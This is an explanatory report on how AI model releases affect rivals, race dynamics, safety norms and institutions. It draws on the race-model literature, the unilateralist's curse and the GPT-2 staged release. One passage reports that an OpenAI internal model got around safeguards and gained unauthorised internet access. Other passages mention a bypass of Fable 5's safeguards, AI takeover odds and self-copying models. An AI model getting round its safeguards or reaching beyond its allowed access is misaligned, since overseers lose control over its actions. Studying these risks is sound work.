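A new model shows rivals what is possible, which helps them decide where to spend their money. It may also give them methods to copy, weights to build on or outputs to train on. If it sells well, investors may put more money into similar projects. Rivals may also conclude that they have less time before someone overtakes them, so they may cut their safety work short.

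| Effect on rivals | Evidence that would measure it | What else could explain the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| They learn what is possible | Hiring, papers and new projects on the same capability after the announcement | They had already started |
| They get methods or outputs | Models built on the published weights; accounts that collect a hosted model's outputs in bulk | They found the method independently |
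| They attract more investment | Funding and chip orders, compared with earlier plans | Investors were already enthusiastic |
| They spend less time on safety | Days between the end of training and release, and how many of those days outside testers had | Testing became faster |

An assessor needs to know what rivals would have done without the release to tell whether it changed their behavior. Recording their expected launch dates before the announcement helps. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed Mythos Preview by only about three weeks, so Anthropic's announcement probably affected only OpenAI's launch plans, if anything.

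Suppose there is a 40% chance that releasing the example model now makes a rival launch its own model three months sooner. Because the rival has weaker safeguards, its model does $0.1 billion more harm than good in each of those months. The expected loss is 0.4 × 3 × $0.1 billion, or $0.12 billion, which is a tenth of the $1.2 billion users gain from having the example model six months earlier. A lasting change in the rival's behavior would matter more. If the release had a 40% chance of permanently reducing how much the rival tests its models, costing society $0.5 billion a year, the expected loss would be $0.2 billion a year. After six years, it would equal the users' entire gain.

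### How openness could tighten a race

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) analyses what happens when developers freely publish their source code, algorithms and scientific ideas. Bostrom expects the short-term effects to be mostly good. One company's use of an algorithm doesn't stop anyone else from using it, so publication spreads the benefits at little expense.

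Over several years, publication could also weaken the incentive to do research, because a company earns less from ideas that its rivals can copy. Some incentives would remain, because a company that publishes its inventions still has a head start, can sell related services, and finds it easier to recruit researchers, who like to publish. Bostrom's best guess is that progress speeds up when one company chooses to be more open, but he is much less sure about the effect of a rule that pushes every company to be open.

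His main concern is the last stage before superintelligence. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in their computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the lead. Suppose a safety method takes six months to install once the rest of the system is finished. A developer with a year's lead can install it and stay ahead, but one with a month's lead would lose first place, perhaps to a company that skips the work. A safety method that makes the system much slower creates the same problem. Having more competitors also makes it more likely that at least one will go ahead without safeguards.

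Over the long term, openness also makes it harder for a small group to keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself, and it lets outsiders look for dangers. Bostrom suspects that developers fool themselves about safety more easily than about capability, because they get more objective feedback about capability. Outside criticism may therefore improve safety more than it improves capability.

The balance of these effects depends partly on whose interests count. Faster progress matters most on the person-affecting view, but whether the leading developer is able to slow down matters more on the impersonal view.

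Bostrom thinks two kinds of openness are good on both views. Sharing safety techniques helps every developer avoid accidents, and being open about goals makes rivals less afraid of what the winner would do. Openness about capabilities has more mixed effects, since it helps governments prepare but may encourage competitors to hurry.

The developer of the example model could follow this advice by publishing its misuse classifiers and testing methods while keeping its training methods private. Open weights help rivals more, because rivals can study and adapt them. But the weights alone don't reveal the training data or the full method, so releasing them probably narrows the gap between developers less than publishing everything would.

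### A mathematical model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

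A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The researchers look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

The simplest case is one in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and each extra win is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the team has also made its AI more dangerous in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, where *n* is the number of teams. The gain and loss balance when

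s = μ / (e × n)

unless this is above 1, in which case every team chooses full safety. With five teams, an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%.

The table shows the chance of disaster when μ is 2, calculated with the researchers' formulas. At that value, capability can vary by twice as much as a team could gain by dropping all its precautions.

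| What teams know | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Less enmity between teams always reduces the danger, and having fewer teams usually does too. Teams are safest when they know least about their own and each other's capabilities, because a team that knows it is weak can compensate by taking risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close has to take risks to stay ahead. In a few cases, where skill matters far more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams slightly reduces the danger by making a weak, reckless team less likely to win.

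The model supports Bostrom's concern about openness. Publishing methods would bring the teams' capabilities closer together, reducing μ. For two teams with an enmity of 1 that know only their own capability, reducing μ from 2 to 1 raises the chance of disaster from 33% to 67%. The result about information also gives developers a reason to be careful about boasting. But Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make it harder for teams to trust each other, and trust is one way to reduce enmity.

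These percentages are not forecasts, because the model assumes a single race with one winner, in which precautions never help a team to win. Real developers launch new AI systems every few months, and customers pay for systems that do what they are told. Nobody has measured μ or *e* for the AI industry either. An assessor can still use the model to ask whether a release would add serious competitors, bring them closer together or make them more hostile.

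### The unilateralist's curse

Harmful releases can happen even if every developer wants only what is best for the world. Suppose five developers have similar models, and publishing the weights of any of them would do more harm than good. If each developer has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging publication safe, the chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9^5, or 59%, so the chance that at least one publishes is 41%. With ten developers, that chance rises to 65%.

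*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the chance that at least one developer releases by mistake as 1 − (1 − p)^N, where *p* is each developer's independent chance of error and *N* is the number of developers. This can happen even if no developer is biased or selfish, because the decision falls to whoever has the most optimistic estimate of the release's value, and in a larger group that estimate is likely to be further from the truth. The problem is worst for irreversible actions such as publishing weights, and milder for hosted access.

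The formula is valid only if the developers' errors are independent. If all five developers relied on the same faulty test, they would tend to be wrong together, and the chance of a harmful release would be closer to 10%.

One remedy is for developers to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This may not produce agreement, and the evidence is sometimes dangerous to share. A developer can also correct for the curse privately, by asking how good the release would be if everyone else had judged it harmful. Careful bidders at an auction similarly bid below their own estimates, because the highest bidder has probably overestimated the value.

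In one of the paper's examples, good and bad initiatives are equally common, and the errors in people's estimates are as large as the real differences in value. A group of two does best if each member acts only when their estimate is at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero. For a group of four, the threshold rises to 1 standard deviation.

The third approach is to let the group decide, even if some members disagree. The developers could follow existing laws or hold a majority vote. In the example with five developers, a vote would approve the harmful release only if at least three were wrong, which has a probability of 0.9%. If a real vote is impossible, a developer can choose to release only when it believes most of the others would approve. In 1974, biologists collectively paused research on recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different organisms) until they agreed on guidelines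 at a conference the next year.

It is less clear who should vote. Developers that can build a dangerous model may be the ones that worried least about building it, and a vote limited to them excludes everyone else the release could harm.

The curse works in reverse when any one member of a group can block something good. If a beneficial release needed approval from five bodies, each with an independent 10% chance of wrongly rejecting it, at least one would reject it 41% of the time. An industry-wide pause has the same weakness, because one developer that misjudges the danger can undermine it.

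Acting alone has also done a lot of good. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. They concede that history does not clearly favour conformity, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds on this point. Bostrom and colleagues respond that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies were often too hostile to independent action, so the curse partly corrected another bias.

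Whether AI developers tend to be too cautious or too bold affects how much they should defer to the group. A company earns money from releasing a model and may lose customers by waiting, so commercial pressure probably worsens the unilateralist's curse. A regulator that fears blame may have the opposite bias. The case for deferring is therefore stronger for a company about to publish weights than for an official deciding whether to allow a useful medical model.

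### When a rival might release anyway

In marginal-risk analysis, a release adds little risk when people can already get a full substitute. This gives some support to developers who argue that withholding a model is pointless because a rival will soon release a similar one. But the rival's release is only a forecast, and the developer's own decision can affect whether it happens.

Suppose publishing the example model's weights would cause $10 billion of damage, and a rival has an 80% chance of publishing similar weights if the developer doesn't. Publishing would still add 20% of the damage, or $2 billion, plus any harm from making the weights available earlier. Now suppose the 80% applies only if the rival expects the developer to publish soon. If the rival were convinced that the developer would hold back, the chance would be 30%, and restraint would prevent 70% of the damage, or $7 billion.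 An assessor who treated the 80% as fixed would underestimate the value of restraint by $5 billion.

Two developers can also persuade themselves to make releases that neither wants. If each would hold back as long as the other did, they mainly need a way to check that the other is holding back. If the profits are so large that each would rather release regardless of what the other does, checking is not enough and someone has to change their incentives, for example through regulation or liability. A developer that says it is forced to release should be able to explain which situation it is in.

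The form of the rival's release matters too, because a hosted model with working safeguards is not a full substitute for open weights.

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0, from February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry.

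Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) explains the change as a collective-action problem, in which each company's best choice depends on what the others do. All developers contribute to the total danger. If one paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the paused company would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

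The policy makes commitments for three situations. The first two concern "highly capable" models, which can broadly replace Anthropic's research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | Delay development and deployment until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer has a significant lead |
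| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make that case | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

None of these commitments requires a delay when a careless competitor is close behind. The critics worry about this case most, and it is probably common, because leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, and its notes on version 3.1 (Anthropic, 2026) clarify that it remains free to do so, but this is much weaker than a promise to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from 8 July, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

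The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to lower its requirements if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

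Critics object that clauses like these can lower standards step by step. Suppose three developers each block 90% of dangerous requests, and one of them drops to 50%. The others could drop to 60% and still be more careful than the first, which might then drop to 40% to win back customers, and so on. Armstrong and colleagues describe the same process: each team cuts its precautions a little in response to the others until none gains by cutting further. OpenAI's condition about overall risk could stop this decline, but only if the company applies it to the combined effect of many small changes.

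The developers reply that a lone pause would leave the least careful company in the lead. This argument is serious when a pause would last longer than the developer's lead and would not influence anyone else. It is weaker for a short pause, which may use up little of that lead. Every company can also make this argument at once, including the careless ones. When a developer promises to stop at a fixed level of danger, rivals at least know what they can rely on. A promise that depends on rivals' conduct requires everyone to know what the others are doing, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack enough information to tell whether its conditions apply.

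### Antitrust limits on coordination

If a lone pause is too risky, companies could pause together, but American antitrust law makes this difficult. It forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce, and an agreement to delay training or releasing models could count as such a restriction. A company can legally pause on its own, and others can follow if they have not agreed to do so. Publicly inviting competitors to pause still carries some risk, since the Federal Trade Commission has brought cases over invitations to collude.

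Amodei raised this problem in September 2026, in his first essay on slowing AI development. The Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wrote that some useful forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" and would need government support. He also urged companies to set voluntary safety standards in the meantime and have outside evaluators check compliance.

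Antitrust law also complicates the remedies for the unilateralist's curse. If five developers voted on whether to publish a model and agreed to obey the result, they might be making an agreement that the law forbids. It would be legally safer for a regulator to decide. Companies can share safety techniques with much less legal risk, because doing so does not limit what they sell.

Government support has been mixed at best. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected the September call to slow down and that China dismissed it as a "Cold War playbook". But more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, according to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*.

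### Anthropic's training delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training, the first main stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January. He said the company wanted to improve its security and alignment and was not responding to an incident. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was also moving more than 100 additional employees, including senior leaders from the teams that build its models, to safety and security work.

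Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model in research on making future models more capable. Amodei proposes a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, for the whole industry.

The delay is a useful test because it is long enough to matter competitively. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports Amodei's view that six weeks is substantial when leading American companies are often only a few months apart. He says Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind, so Anthropic could wait six weeks without letting a Chinese company overtake it. An American rival is more likely to overtake it in that time.

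*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, responded the same day with an essay proposing shared safety standards for more powerful models and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. These proposals for the industry do not amount to a matching delay. OpenAI had already delayed training its own most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access, so that delay is not an example of a company copying Anthropic.

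Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators was an earlier test of how rivals respond. Altman said within days, in September, that OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes both commitments but says that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a model, so this episode is weak evidence of whether rivals will copy the delay.

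Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. If investors don't punish a short delay, other companies have less reason to fear one. But the shares had been trading for less than two weeks, and a share price can move for many reasons in one morning.

Critics also question whether Anthropic's example does more good than harm. Mowshowitz argues that a careful company at the frontier encourages its rivals to build superintelligence faster, and that it could set the same example from second place. An assessor estimating Anthropic's full influence would have to count the competition it adds as well as the practices it spreads, and the added competition could easily have a larger effect than six weeks of restraint.

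On 5 December, it was too early to tell whether rivals would copy the delay. Anthropic may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, or may make up the lost time later. Rivals could delay their own training, keep to their plans or speed up to take advantage. To find out, researchers would need to compare when rivals start their next large training runs with the start dates they had set before 30 November. Companies usually keep both dates secret, but evaluators working inside them might be able to check.

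## Estimating lasting effects on institutions and norms

If rivals copy Anthropic's training delay, they may do it only once, or such delays may become normal practice for decades. An assessor who counts effects like these has to estimate how much they matter, how long they last and whether they would have happened anyway. Because the evidence is thin, a method is useful mainly for showing which guess the answer depends on.

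### Significance, persistence and contingency

*The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) divides a lasting effect into three factors. The effect can be any state of affairs that a decision brings about, such as a law or an industry practice.

| Factor | Definition | Question for a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Significance | Value added per extra year that the practice exists because of the decision | How much better or worse is a year with this practice than a year without it? |
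| Persistence | Total time the practice lasts | Once it exists, how long will it last? |
| Contingency | Extra time as a share of the total time | For what share of that time would the practice not have existed if the developer had chosen differently? |

Multiplying the three factors gives the total value that the decision adds or destroys.

Suppose that releasing the example model early sets a precedent for lighter testing, which costs society $0.1 billion a year. Each year there is a 5% chance that outside events, such as a new law or a serious accident, end the precedent, so it lasts 20 years on average. If nobody else would ever have set the precedent, the expected loss is $2 billion.

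If another developer would have set the same precedent two years later, the early release adds only the first year and a 95% chance of the second, or 1.95 expected years. Contingency is 1.95/20, about 10%, and the expected loss falls to about $0.2 billion.

| When another developer would set the precedent | Extra years due to this release | Contingency | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years later | 1.95 | 10% | $0.2 billion |
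| 10 years later | 8.0 | 40% | $0.8 billion |
| 30 years later | 15.7 | 79% | $1.6 billion |
| Never | 20 | 100% | $2 billion |

When another developer is only two years behind, how long the precedent lasts hardly matters. Even if it lasted 100 years on average, the release would account for only 1.99 of them. The assessor's time is then better spent finding out who else was about to do the same thing. If there is a 70% chance that another developer would follow in two years and a 30% chance that nobody ever would, the release accounts for about 7.4 years on average, and more than four-fifths of that comes from the 30% case.

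Multiplying average persistence by average contingency can give the wrong answer. A practice that suits every company might last 35 years but would have arisen anyway, while an unusual one might last five years and depend entirely on one developer. If the two cases are equally likely, average persistence is 20 years and average contingency is 50%, which suggests 10 extra years. The correct figure is 2.5 years, the average of zero extra years in the first case and five in the second. To avoid this error, MacAskill and colleagues suggest dividing the expected extra time by the expected total time, which gives a contingency of 12.5%.

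A safety practice can also prevent less harm in the years gained by introducing it early than in later years. Suppose it would prevent 1 unit of harm in the first year and 2, 4 and 8 units in the next three, as AI becomes more powerful. If a developer introduces it in the first year and it would otherwise have started in the third, the developer adds two of the four years but only 3 of the 15 units.

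The method works best when a decision changes how long a practice lasts. If a decision makes a rule stricter without making it last longer, it adds no time, so the formula for significance would divide by zero. MacAskill and colleagues offer a second version for such cases, in which significance is the rule's average value per year and contingency is the share of its total value that depends on the decision.

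### How lasting effects fade

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney examines whether people can predict their effects on the far future well enough to guide their decisions. He compares spending $1 million on public health today with spending it to reduce the risk of human extinction. The second option succeeds only if it puts the world in a better state and that state lasts.

Two kinds of events can cancel the difference. Something may later destroy the better state, or something may bring it about even in the world where nobody spent the money. If these events together happen at a constant yearly rate *r*, the chance that the difference survives for *t* years is e^(−rt). Suppose the better state is worth *v* a year and the spending raises its probability by *p*. If *v* stays the same and the future is long, the expected value is about

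p × v / r

The rate *r* therefore works like a discount rate, even for someone who cares equally about people in every century.

In the example, outside events end the precedent at a rate of 0.05 a year. If another developer would otherwise set it at a rate of 0.5 a year, the two rates add up to 0.55, and the difference made by the release lasts 1.8 years on average. Even if no other developer would ever set the precedent, the difference has only an 8% chance of lasting 50 years and a 0.7% chance of lasting 100.

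Tarsney chooses figures unfavourable to longtermism. He assumes, for example, that $1 million lowers the risk of extinction by only 2 in 100 trillion. Preventing extinction is then a better use of the money than public health only if *r* is below about 1 in 80 million a year when humanity stays on Earth, or about 1 in 7,400 a year when it settles other star systems. If $1 million instead lowers the risk by 1 in 10 billion, and a future civilisation produces 100 times as much value as today's, the limit for an Earth-bound humanity rises to about 1 in 170 a year.

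He expects changes to institutions and values to fade faster than the benefits of protection against extinction, because later generations can undo them or make the same changes themselves. Most effects of an AI release on norms should therefore occur within years or decades.

The exception is a norm that becomes very hard to change. Suppose a precedent has a 90% chance of ending at a rate of 5% a year and a 10% chance of becoming entrenched and ending at only 0.1% a year. It then lasts 118 years on average, and the entrenched case accounts for 100 of those years. Similarly, once Tarsney allows small chances of very stable civilisations and vast future populations, the long-term option has a much higher expected value, but this advantage may depend on tiny probabilities. An assessor should therefore give the result with and without the entrenched case, and name what would entrench the norm,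 such as a constitutional rule or one company's permanent lead.

### GPT-2 and staged release

OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 is the best-documented attempt to set a norm through a release decision. In February 2019 the company published only a much smaller version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that people could use such models to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate spam and phishing. OpenAI called its decision an experiment. It knew that other researchers could reproduce GPT-2, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss what to publish. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model in November.

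OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse by the time it released the full GPT-2 model, after withholding it for nine months. People gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, slightly above the 6.72 for a version half its size that was already public. Outside researchers had shown that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too little to rely on alone. The lack of visible misuse doesn't prove the original fears were wrong, because the full model was private for those nine months and OpenAI could not observe everything people did with the smaller ones.

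Some developers followed OpenAI's example. In August, OpenAI reported that Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington had adopted a similar staged approach. According to Lawfare, the start-up AI21 Labs published only a small version of its text generator, reasoning that it matched the size of models already public. But also in August, two graduate students at Brown University published a model roughly as good as the full GPT-2, and Salesforce published a slightly larger one in September. OpenAI's restraint therefore kept this capability off the open internet for about six months.

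The order of events alone can't show that OpenAI influenced anyone. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral dissertation on how AI researchers share their work, provides better evidence from 42 interviews. Grover's lead author, from the Allen Institute team, was not worried about the model's dangers, but he held back the largest version at first because publishing it might "rub people the wrong way". An OpenAI employee said that the chip company NVIDIA had kept its own large model private to avoid bad publicity after OpenAI's warnings.

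Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he would publish his own copy of GPT-2. He still planned to do so after OpenAI staff explained the possible harms. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make superintelligent AI safe, then told him that GPT-2 would probably do little harm, but that a norm of caution would matter for later, more dangerous systems. Leahy changed his mind at once. His copy turned out to be much worse than the original, so his decision mattered more for the norm than for the spread of the capability.

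Shevlane's interviews also reveal an effect in the other direction, as withholding GPT-2 created some of the demand for copies. Leahy said OpenAI's secrecy had made copying the model more attractive to him. Google gave him computing time that he valued at about $43,000, and one of the Brown students thought Google wanted to promote its chips by having people train large models on them. An OpenAI employee admitted that the spread of similar models contributed to the final release.

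These interviews are fairly strong evidence that OpenAI changed several decisions in 2019, but much weaker evidence of a lasting norm. OpenAI staged the release of its image model CLIP in 2021 for similar reasons, but that shows only that one company kept its practice. Developers now routinely publish the weights of models far more capable than GPT-2. Many widen access in steps, but they might do so even without OpenAI's precedent, because a gradual launch lets them fix faults and manage demand.

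### The spread of safety frameworks

Frontier safety frameworks, in which a company says how it will test for severe dangers and respond to them, have spread further than staged release did in 2019. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and four more joined later.

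In its February 2026 review, Anthropic wrote that its policy had encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar ones within a few months. It added that the principles behind such policies had informed laws in California and New York and a code of practice in the European Union. Anthropic has an interest in this account, and other causes are plausible. METR, which evaluates AI models, had proposed the idea before any company adopted it, and governments pressed for the commitments in Seoul.

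If the Seoul commitments would have happened without Anthropic's policy, the company brought the practice forward by about eight months. Its contribution was larger if governments modelled the commitments on policies that already existed. Interviews like Shevlane's and dated drafts that show when each company started work could help settle which is true.

Counting companies also overstates how far the practice spread. According to METR, all twelve policies describe safeguards for deployed models, but only nine give conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. Companies more often copied the commitments that were easier to keep. Anthropic has since weakened its original promise to pause. The frameworks may still last, because some states and the European Union now expect or require companies to publish one, but their contents could become less demanding over the decades.

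Anthropic also hoped that its capability thresholds would create agreement about danger, and admits that this mostly failed. Its models came close to the thresholds without clearly passing them. In biology, the models did so well on quick tests that Anthropic could not argue that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that it was high. Anthropic supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous. By the time such studies end, more powerful models are available.

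### How institutions adapt

Other institutions have the same problem with speed. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) examines how society can reduce the harm from a capability without changing the capability or who has it. The paper groups measures by when they take effect. Avoidance makes harmful use less likely, defence stops that use from causing initial damage, and remedy limits the harm that follows. If criminals used the example model against hospitals, police could pursue them across borders (avoidance), software makers could fix the flaws (defence), and hospitals could keep backup systems so that treatment continues (remedy).

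Institutions adapt by repeatedly identifying and assessing a risk, choosing a response, and then carrying it out and measuring the result. Each step can fail. Societies, for example, took decades to act after the dangers of smoking were widely understood.

An assessor can compare the length of this cycle with the pace of releases. Suppose a health regulator needs 18 months to complete one cycle and attackers get a much better tool every six months. By the time the regulator finishes, attackers are three generations beyond the tool it studied. Delaying one release by six months gives the regulator a third of the time it needs, but only once, whereas quicker incident reports and standing powers to act would help with every later model too. Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release because it gives institutions more time, but they warn that some damage may be permanent if a response comes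 late.

### Dependence on AI

Adaptation can itself make people dependent on AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humanity could lose control of its future without any sudden takeover. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and cultures need people to create them and pass them on. If AI can fill these roles better or more cheaply, institutions have less reason to serve human interests.

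Competition pushes companies and countries to hand control to AI, because those that keep people in charge may lose to those that don't. The economic, political and cultural effects also reinforce each other. Companies that earn their money from AI can lobby for rules that favour more automation, and AI-produced media can make those rules seem normal. By the time people want to reverse the change, they may no longer have the economic or political power to do so.

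Bernardi and colleagues describe a similar path in which nobody intends harm. Institutions hand decisions to AI because it seems more efficient, the decisions become too complicated for people to check, and the institutions then rely on AI to audit them. The researchers suggest limiting automation in critical roles until systems prove trustworthy and requiring human approval for the most important decisions.

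The argument is weaker if AI systems faithfully serve their users. Such systems could warn citizens that they were losing influence and help them organise. People could also keep their income by owning shares in AI companies or by voting for taxes on them. This assumes that voting and property rules survive while human labour loses its value. Oil-rich countries are a rough comparison, since their governments often need taxpayers less. Some are dictatorships, but Norway, which was a stable democracy before it found oil, has remained one. This suggests that the outcome depends heavily on the institutions a country has before the change.

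The main difficulty in assessing a single release is contingency. Gradual disempowerment would result from thousands of decisions by many developers and customers, so an assessor can infer little about one model from even an enormous total loss. An assessor can look for specific signs that a release would make reliance harder to reverse, such as a hospital dismissing the staff who could do the work by hand. The 19-day suspension of Anthropic's models was a partial test of such reliance. Most of the developers in Hua's study switched to an older model without an obvious drop in output, so they did not depend on one particular model, though they may still have depended on AI.

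### Restricted access and the concentration of power

Restricting access can also have lasting effects on who holds power. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) identifies a tension between reducing risks and concentrating power. A developer that keeps a model closed can block attackers, but it also decides which researchers, companies and countries may use it.

Events in June 2026 showed both private and public power over access. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) reports that when Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, certain requests went to an older, weaker model. Anthropic normally told the user about the switch, but not when it suspected them of using the answers to train another model. Researchers objected, and on 11 June Anthropic apologised and made these switches visible too.

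On 12 June, Amazon told senior White House officials about a way around Fable's safeguards. The White House responded with the export-control order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone because complying was too complicated.

The government treated similar models differently. After a 22 June update, GPT-5.5-Cyber, OpenAI's model for security work, scored 85.6% on a test of reproducing known software flaws, compared with 83.8% for Mythos 5. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* found no comparable restriction on the OpenAI model and mentioned reports that personality clashes had contributed to the order against Anthropic. Anthropic had also argued publicly with the administration over military use of its models. A safety concern, such as the bypass in Fable, could be the reason for the difference,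 but the White House gave Axios no explanation.

In a commentary, the Stimson Center argues that restrictions like these concentrate control in a few companies and agencies, and draw money and attention away from fixing weak systems. They also show other countries that the United States can cut off their access at any time, which may push them towards Chinese models. The Center accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos as the first model of its kind, but warns that less careful actors could exploit the precedent.

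This is a good reason to count concentration of power as a harm of withholding, but not a reason to end every restriction. Publishing the weights of a dangerous model also gives power to criminals, and the people whose hospital they attack gain no control over AI. A restriction is less likely to entrench anyone's power if it has an expiry date, published criteria for access and an independent appeals process. The June order lasted less than three weeks, so its direct effects were limited. It matters in the long term mainly because it showed that the government can make a company withdraw a leading model within days, and later governments may use the same method for other reasons.

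### Open weights as protection against larger risks

Some people think that releasing open weights could make the long-term future safer even if it kills people in the near term. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) considers models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. He guesses that releasing their weights would cause about 100,000 more expected deaths a year than if there were only closed models with good safeguards.

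Most of these expected deaths come from a small chance of a very large disaster. COVID-19 killed around 30 million people, and Greenblatt thinks such open models would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of 0.1 points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year, so his total requires an increase of about 0.33 points or some chance of a much deadlier pandemic. He describes the estimate as very uncertain, partly because nobody knows how many capable terrorists would try.

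He still thinks the benefits probably outweigh these deaths, because open weights could reduce the risk that people lose control of much more powerful AI. Outside researchers could study the models freely, and the public would see what AI can do. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30% and expects takeover and other dangers to kill perhaps 20% of humanity on average.

An expected loss of 20% of the 8.3 billion people alive is about 1.7 billion deaths. Open weights would save as many people as they killed in a year if they reduced those expected deaths by 0.006%. For someone who expects advanced AI to kill 0.2% of humanity, the break-even reduction would be 0.6%.

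The required reduction is so small that the argument depends mostly on whether open weights reduce the danger at all. Greenblatt acknowledges that they also help outsiders make AI more capable, which could increase the danger. Suppose open weights change the danger by 0.1% of its size, but nobody is sure in which direction. If there is a 55% chance that they reduce it, they save about 166,000 lives on average, but if the chance is 52%, they save only about 66,000, fewer than the deaths they cause. Nobody can currently estimate this chance precisely enough to distinguish the two cases.

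The events of 2026 cast doubt on public awareness as a benefit of releasing weights. Mythos Preview went only to selected partners, yet it alarmed governments and apparently prompted an executive order. A developer can also demonstrate a danger or invite independent testers without publishing weights. Outside research is a stronger reason for release, because some safety work requires full access to a model. But Greenblatt notes that companies could provide much of this access to safety researchers, which would make open weights considerably less valuable.

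However, he expects open weights to become harmful once models can speed up progress in AI algorithms by about 50%, or can copy themselves and survive without human help. Open-weight models have improved greatly since he wrote in 2025, so an assessor would have to test a new model for these abilities before using his argument.

Greenblatt does not campaign for such releases. He thinks a company would be acting aggressively if it made one without approval from an impartial and legitimate body. He wants developers to remove dangerous virology data from training, which he guesses could cut the risk by half or two-thirds. He also wants them to support better screening of synthetic DNA orders. Both measures would save lives whether or not releasing open weights is a good idea.

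He also rejects the argument for opposing fairly safe open-weight releases now to set a precedent against dangerous ones later. He thinks this would require a hard political fight for an uncertain gain. The GPT-2 case partly supports him, since other developers published equivalent models within months. But OpenAI set that precedent through its own conduct, without a political campaign, and it still persuaded some researchers who did not think the model was dangerous.

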